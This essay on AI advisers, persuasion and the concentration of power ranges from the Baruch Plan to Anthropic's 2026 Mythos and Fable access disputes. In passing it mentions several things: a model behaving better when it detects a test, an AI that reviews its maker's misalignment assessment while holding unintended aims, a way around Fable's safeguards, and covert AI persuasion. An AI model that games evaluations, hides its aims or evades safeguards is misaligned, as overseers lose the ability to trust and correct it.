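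People may also fail to benefit from good advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Andrew Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Without a user involved, the AI models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35% of cases. They were also no better at choosing where to seek help than people who used their usual methods, such as a search engine. Users often left out important details and did not always pick the right suggestion from several.

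An AI adviser's errors can also do harm. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, Matthew DeVerna and colleagues (2024) showed 2,159 people political headlines, some with ChatGPT's assessment of whether they were true. The model correctly labelled 90% of the false headlines, but its help did not improve people's judgement on average. When it wrongly labelled a true headline false, people believed the headline less.

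All three experiments used models that are now badly out of date. Newer models make fewer mistakes and may be better at getting missing details from users. But in the medical experiment the models could already produce the right answer nearly every time, so more knowledge alone would not have helped much. The difficulty was in the conversation, and somebody would have to repeat the experiment with current models to find out how much of it remains.

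### A proof that nobody needs to read

People can sometimes rely on an expert's answer without understanding it or trusting the expert. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Reading it at one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would take about sixteen years. Lean's community certified the proof as correct the next day.

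The checking works because each step of the proof has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a fairly small program can test whether it does. The program can do this without any information about why the proof works or who wrote it. People still have to make sure that the program is sound, that the proof makes no illegitimate assumptions, and that the statement it proves is the Riemann hypothesis. That statement takes only a few lines, which many mathematicians can read, including those with no connection to Anthropic. A layperson still has to trust somebody, but she can choose any of these mathematicians, and they have a reason to check carefully because they would enjoy finding a mistake.

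If this kind of verification worked for government, it would undermine Russell's argument, because the public could use experts' results without giving them any power. It does work for some public questions. Finding a cheaper bus timetable for a city may take a lot of computing, but anyone with a spreadsheet can check that every route still has a bus and that no driver works fourteen hours without a break.

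Most policy questions are harder to formalise. To state "Will this reactor be safe for another twenty years?" in Lean, somebody must first decide how much risk counts as safe, which is a value judgement. The answer also depends on facts about steel, earthquakes and tired operators. A computer can check the reasoning but not the measurements, so it would not catch a wrong estimate of the earthquake risk. A proof must also state everything it assumes, and people would disagree about which considerations to leave out.

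Computer checking could still narrow some disputes. If METR had been able to publish the redacted data, anyone could have rerun its calculations and seen how much the results depended on each assumption. People would then have had only the assumptions to argue about, which is where most of the disagreement belongs.

### Advice that persuades

An adviser who can explain a subject to anyone can also talk people into things. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations are important evidence because people give up nothing when they change a survey answer.

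More persuasive advice may also be less accurate. In an earlier experiment, published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg and other colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with one of nineteen models. The models persuaded people best when they packed their answers with facts and evidence. But the training and instructions that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. This is bad for people who cannot check the facts, because an answer full of statistics sounds like one an honest expert would give.

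AI persuasion can correct false beliefs as well as spread them. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in 2024 that a short conversation with an AI reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about a fifth on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. Because the same ability can do both, much depends on who decides what the AI argues for.

A company could try to move public opinion secretly by having its chatbot lean slightly one way in millions of conversations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a similar tactic in an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after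 a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people.

This is fairly good news for democracy, because the method that worked best was the one that users, journalists and rival companies could see. But the evidence covers only one policy and eight weeks, and a one-point shift could decide a close election if it carried over to votes. Open persuasion could also do harm. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to support a merger between two AI companies knows that she is getting an argument, but she may not know enough to see what is missing from it.

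### Many voters and few advisers

Russell worried that a few newspapers gave a whole country the same opinions. AI advice could have a similar effect even if every supplier were honest, because voters who consult the same model share its mistakes.

Suppose 101 voters face a yes-or-no question that has a right answer, and each follows a different adviser who is right 70% of the time. If the advisers err independently, the majority will be wrong less than once in ten thousand votes. Suppose everybody then switches to a single AI that is right 90% of the time. Each voter is better informed, but the majority is wrong one time in ten because all the voters make the same mistakes. If the voters instead divide about evenly among three such AIs that err independently, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time.

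Each voter therefore has a good reason to use the best adviser available, even though the group would do better if some voters used a different one. Having several suppliers helps, but probably by less than these numbers. AI companies train their models on much of the same text and copy each other's methods, so their models are likely to share many mistakes. The companies also share some interests, for instance in how strictly governments regulate AI.

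The problem is worst when the question is about the AI companies themselves, because most people who want help judging such a company will ask a model that one of them built. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company already has its own model, Claude, review its assessment of misalignment. That review may catch real errors, but it is least reliable in the case that matters most, where Claude has aims that its makers did not intend.

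AI advisers are easier to test than the civil servants and central bankers whom Russell had in mind. Researchers can ask a chatbot the same question ten thousand times, posing as a different person each time, to see whether the answers change. They could discover that it praises its maker or gives different facts to voters of different parties. But they need to know that they are testing the same model that everyone else uses, and that it does not behave better when it detects a test. Checking either requires access that, in most places, the companies can still refuse.

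## Would advanced AI be safer in few hands?

AI companies have a good reason to keep some of their models' abilities from the public. A model that can find a security flaw in a hospital's computer system can help the hospital fix it or help a thief break in, and if anybody can use such a model, somebody will misuse it. But restricting it to a few people gives them a large advantage over everyone else.

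Suppose a million people could use an AI to design a dangerous virus, and each had one chance in ten million of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one would do it is about 10%. If three companies kept the AI to themselves, and each had one chance in a hundred of using it to seize power, the chance that at least one would do so is about 3%. With these invented numbers, disaster is less likely if only the three companies have the AI, but a government that nobody can remove might last indefinitely, unlike an epidemic. The million users would also include many of the people who could develop a vaccine or expose a plot.

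### One authority for the atom

Russell faced a similar choice over the atomic bomb and firmly favoured a single authority. In a 1949 lecture that became the last chapter of his 1952 book, he argued that wars between scientific nations would keep lowering the level of civilisation until nobody could make scientific weapons, unless one power or group of powers won and set up a world government. He gave mankind about fifty years to choose "between Reason and Death". By reason he meant obeying an international authority even when its decisions seemed unjust. A wartime essay quoted in the Global Governance Forum's *Bertrand Russell* shows that he wanted such an authority before anyone had built a bomb.

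For a few months in 1946, the United States proposed something similar for atomic energy alone. A board of consultants, with Oppenheimer as its physicist, recommended an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the materials and plants needed to make a bomb, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. The board relied on ownership more than inspection. An inspector who finds a country running a uranium plant has to work out whether it is for bombs or electricity. If only the authority may run such plants, a country that runs one is breaking the rules whatever the plant is for.

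Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the plan to a United Nations commission on 14 June. "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead," he began (Williams, 2005). He added that violators would be certain to face punishment, which no country could veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the bomb first and discussing controls afterwards. The commission adopted Baruch's plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946). But the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, and the plan failed within months.

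The Baruch Plan probably never had a chance. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build his own bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko's judgement, forty years later, that Stalin would not have given up the programme and knew that Truman would not give up American bombs either.

The order of the steps was another obstacle. The plan began with a survey of Soviet uranium, while the Americans kept their bombs. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union's only bargaining strengths were the secrecy of its research and of its raw materials, and that Washington wanted both revealed before deciding whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, add that inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed too many Soviet military secrets.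 They think the plan faced so many obstacles that better diplomacy would not have saved it.

Time's *Atomic Age* pointed out during the negotiations that a country willing to break the treaty would probably also refuse to accept the punishments Baruch proposed. Enforcing the monopoly could therefore mean going to war.

### Russell's ultimatum

Russell accepted this. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, shows that from 1945 to 1947 he publicly wanted the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it agreed to international control, and that he expected it to give in. Hayhurst (1991) counts at least twelve occasions between 1945 and 1949 on which he called for pressure of some kind. By May 1948, after the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia, he still favoured the ultimatum, but he wrote in a private letter that he no longer thought the Russians would "yield without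 war".

The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, ended any hope of a quick victory. After Stalin died and both sides had hydrogen bombs, Russell campaigned for disarmament and better relations with the communist countries. In 1959 he told an interviewer that he did not regret his earlier view, because the Russians would probably have given way. But Hayhurst reports that Russell came to regret that view.

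Russell's ultimatum shows how dangerous it can be to set up a monopoly, even for good reasons. Whoever is ahead has a reason to threaten or attack rivals before they catch up.

As Perkins notes, Russell also underestimated the chance that the two sides would coexist. His fifty years ended around the turn of the century with neither a world government nor a nuclear war. This is weaker evidence against him than it seems, because a 1% risk of nuclear war each year would have left a 46% chance of getting through the 77 years since the first Soviet test. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, had to decide whether a warning of five American missiles was real, and he guessed correctly that it was not.

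### A single project for AI

Some people want a comparable authority for AI. In 2023 Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, and two colleagues proposed an international consortium that would be the only body allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI to kill everyone if anybody builds it soon, published a draft treaty in November 2025. It would limit the size of training runs and gather AI chips in places that inspectors could monitor. The same year, Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar suggested a less restrictive model based on Intelsat, the American-led consortium that built the first global system of communications satellites. The United States began with about 61% of the votes in Intelsat, which made the arrangement easier for the US government to accept.

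The best argument for a single project is that, with no rivals, it could stop after a worrying test result and spend a year finding out what went wrong. A company that has rivals may lose its lead to a less careful one if it pauses. A single project would also have only one set of models to protect from thieves.

However, most of the obstacles of 1946 would return, and some would be worse. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that private companies develop most AI, that much of the science is public, and that AI is already in use all over the world. An AI project is also harder to detect than a nuclear test. A country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can survive an attack and retaliate, but AI has no obvious level beyond which improvements stop being useful, so a country could gain more by cheating on an AI agreement. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* concludes that governments resist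 giving up sovereignty even when it would be in their interest, and that an AI treaty should make it easier for them to do so.

A more modest agreement might have a better chance. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) notes that governments settled in 1957 for the International Atomic Energy Agency, which was much weaker than the authority Baruch had proposed. The agency inspects reactors and nuclear material but lets countries own them. It has not stopped every country that wanted a bomb, but it has made secret programmes harder to run.

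A successful single project would also risk an extreme form of oligarchy. If its directors misused its AI, nobody outside the project would have AI good enough to resist them. Russell wanted his world government to leave as much power as possible to smaller bodies, but it is hard to see how this would work for a project meant to have no equal.

One country could try to build a monopoly alone, which would need no treaty but would bring back the problem of the ultimatum. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that rivals would sabotage or even attack such a project rather than submit to its owner. They were thinking mainly of the United States and China, both of which have nuclear weapons.

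### A few companies under supervision

Anthropic favours leaving advanced AI with competing companies but letting governments block unsafe releases. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said governments should have this power and use it through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

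Officials can supervise five companies more easily than five thousand. Having several companies instead of a single project also lets a customer who distrusts one go to another, and gives the companies a reason to expose one another's mistakes. But this arrangement leaves a small group of companies and officials to decide who gets which abilities. The United States had no such law in 2026, and the treatment of one family of models shows how companies and officials made these decisions without one.

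### Who decided about Mythos?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company would not release the model to the public. Instead, it gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than forty other organisations that maintain important software, so they could fix their systems before attackers had similar tools.

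Anthropic was able to make this choice because it owned the model. It had talked to American officials, but no law required it to hold the model back or specified whom to protect first. The choice was probably good for most people, because they use software from these companies. Even so, a private company had decided that one of the world's largest banks could look for security flaws in its systems before smaller banks could. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually take over such work. It later extended access to about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries.

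On 9 June Anthropic released two more models of the same class. Claude Mythos 5 went to vetted partners, and Claude Fable 5 went to the public with safeguards that limited its use in risky areas. Three days later, the government ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

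The government's letter did not detail the danger. Anthropic believed that someone had shown officials a way around Fable's safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read software and fix its flaws. The company complied, though it said that other public models could find the same flaws without any trick.

The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on rules for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the restrictions. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a fragile truce.

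Anthropic's engineers presumably knew far more about Fable than the Commerce Department did, but they lost the dispute in a single evening, so this was not a case of experts ruling because nobody could check their work. The officials had a better claim to decide than the company, since they answered to an elected president and acted under laws Congress had passed. But they published no evidence that voters or Congress could have used to judge the decision. Foreign users had no vote, and some European politicians complained that Washington had a "kill switch".

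That same month, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners because officials had asked it to, without an order. President Trump had also signed an executive order inviting companies to show the government their most capable models up to thirty days before giving trusted partners access. Participation is voluntary, but after what happened to Fable, a company might hesitate to decline.

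Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. As of late 2026, security teams and biologists can apply to use it with fewer restrictions, and Anthropic decides which of them qualify. The company also influences how the public hears about the dispute. Willison (2026) quotes a notice in which Anthropic instructs Claude to confirm the suspension if anyone asks, and to give a fair account instead of an opinion. The instruction is sensible, but Anthropic is a party to the dispute.

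### The case for openness

The computer scientist Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, argued in July 2026 that safety had become a reason for a few companies to decide who may work on the most advanced AI. He accepted that AI could help people make biological weapons, but objected that hardly anyone questioned the assumption that centralising access was the remedy. Anthropic, for example, had a policy that could secretly make its model's answers worse for users who seemed to be training a competing AI, and dropped it after researchers objected. Konwinski thought the real problem was that the company had assumed it had the right to make that decision.

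Konwinski also thinks that secrecy makes AI less safe. Aviation and medicine improved because many people could look for mistakes and challenge accepted ideas, but a university researcher today can hardly study the best models without joining the company that built them. Konwinski co-founded Databricks and Perplexity, which would both benefit from wider access to AI, but this does not weaken his argument about mistakes.

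The usual reply is that nobody can recall an ability after publishing it. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours, but if it had published the model's weights on 9 June, the order of 12 June would have achieved very little, because people all over the world would have had their own copies. A supporter of openness could answer that this is an advantage, because a hospital in Berlin that runs its own copy does not have to worry about an order from the US government.

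The case for restricting access to a model depends on what the model can do. Software companies can repair a flaw and send the repair to millions of computers in a few days, so restricting access for a few months could prevent a great deal of harm, and there may be less reason to continue after that. The best open-weight models are only some months behind, so the effect of a restriction may not last longer than that anyway. In biology, the case for keeping an ability in few hands is much stronger, even for years, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than repairing software, and many people may die in the meantime.

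Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, would rather strengthen defences than try to stop dangerous abilities from spreading. They worry that restrictions would make people dependent on a few companies, so that one failure could affect everyone. Their argument is convincing for computer security, where defenders can use the same AI as attackers, but less so where attacking is much easier than defending.

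Konwinski proposes a research commons with public and charitable funding, where scientists from many institutions could study the most advanced models and have enough computing power to build their own. His proposal would not require companies to publish everything. He admits the commons could not match the largest companies' budgets. It could still give outsiders the knowledge to challenge those companies, although somebody would have to choose which scientists to let in and what they could take with them.

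### Requiring several people to agree

If dangerous abilities have to be limited to a few people, those people could at least be ones who do not take orders from one another. One proposal would require several parties to approve the most important uses of AI, such as changing who commands a military system. This would mainly prevent a coup by one person or faction.

Suppose three officials decide independently, and each has a 5% chance of approving an improper request and a 5% chance of refusing a proper one.

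| Rule | Improper request approved | Proper request refused |
|---|---|---|
| One official decides | 5% | 5% |
| Two of the three must agree | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| All three must agree | 0.01% | 14% |

Requiring two of the three reduces both kinds of mistake. Requiring all three almost eliminates improper approvals, but it blocks one proper request in seven, which could be disastrous during an attack.

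These figures depend on the officials being independent. If a president can dismiss all three, their three votes may amount to one. American nuclear weapons have this problem. Two officers have to act together to launch a missile, but the president can order a launch without anyone's agreement. A similar rule for AI would have to bind the person at the top. Courts or a legislature would need to enforce it, with their own inspectors in the data centres, because whoever controls the computers could otherwise remove the software that requires a second approval.

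### AI that refuses

Companies could also train AI systems not to help anyone seize power. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic says it wants Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic itself asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Such refusals could restore some of the protection people had when rulers depended on soldiers and officials who could refuse.

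The model would need to recognise an illegitimate order, though, which can be difficult. On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. He was the lawful president, and the constitution allowed martial law in some circumstances. Many soldiers moved slowly, and within hours the legislators who had got inside voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. The Constitutional Court did not rule against Yoon until four months later. An AI guarding the doors that night would have had to decide whether to obey without the court's ruling, and every copy would probably have made the same decision.

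Whoever wrote the AI's rules would have a good deal of power in a constitutional crisis. The company would be the first to enforce those rules, but it could also train another version without them. Anthropic says its constitution covers its general models and that some specialised ones do not fully fit it. Outside evaluators would have to test the version the army uses, and the law would have to forbid the army from retraining it in secret.

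### The same AI for rival branches

Parliaments, courts and opposition parties could get AI as good as the executive's. This would make it harder for a president to win an argument just because nobody else could check the forecasts, though it would not protect against armed drones. In Hadshar's scenario, where a company's economic models defeat a proposal to block its merger, a legislature with its own AI could test the models' assumptions, though it should probably use a different company's AI.

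A legislature could use its control of public money to require any company that sells AI to the executive to offer the same model to the legislature and the courts, on the same day and at the same price. But a subscription can be cut off. When the Commerce Department's order took Fable 5 offline in June, every customer lost access, as would any member of Congress who had been using it to examine the order. To be sure of keeping its AI during a dispute with the president, Congress would need a copy on its own computers and staff who could run it.
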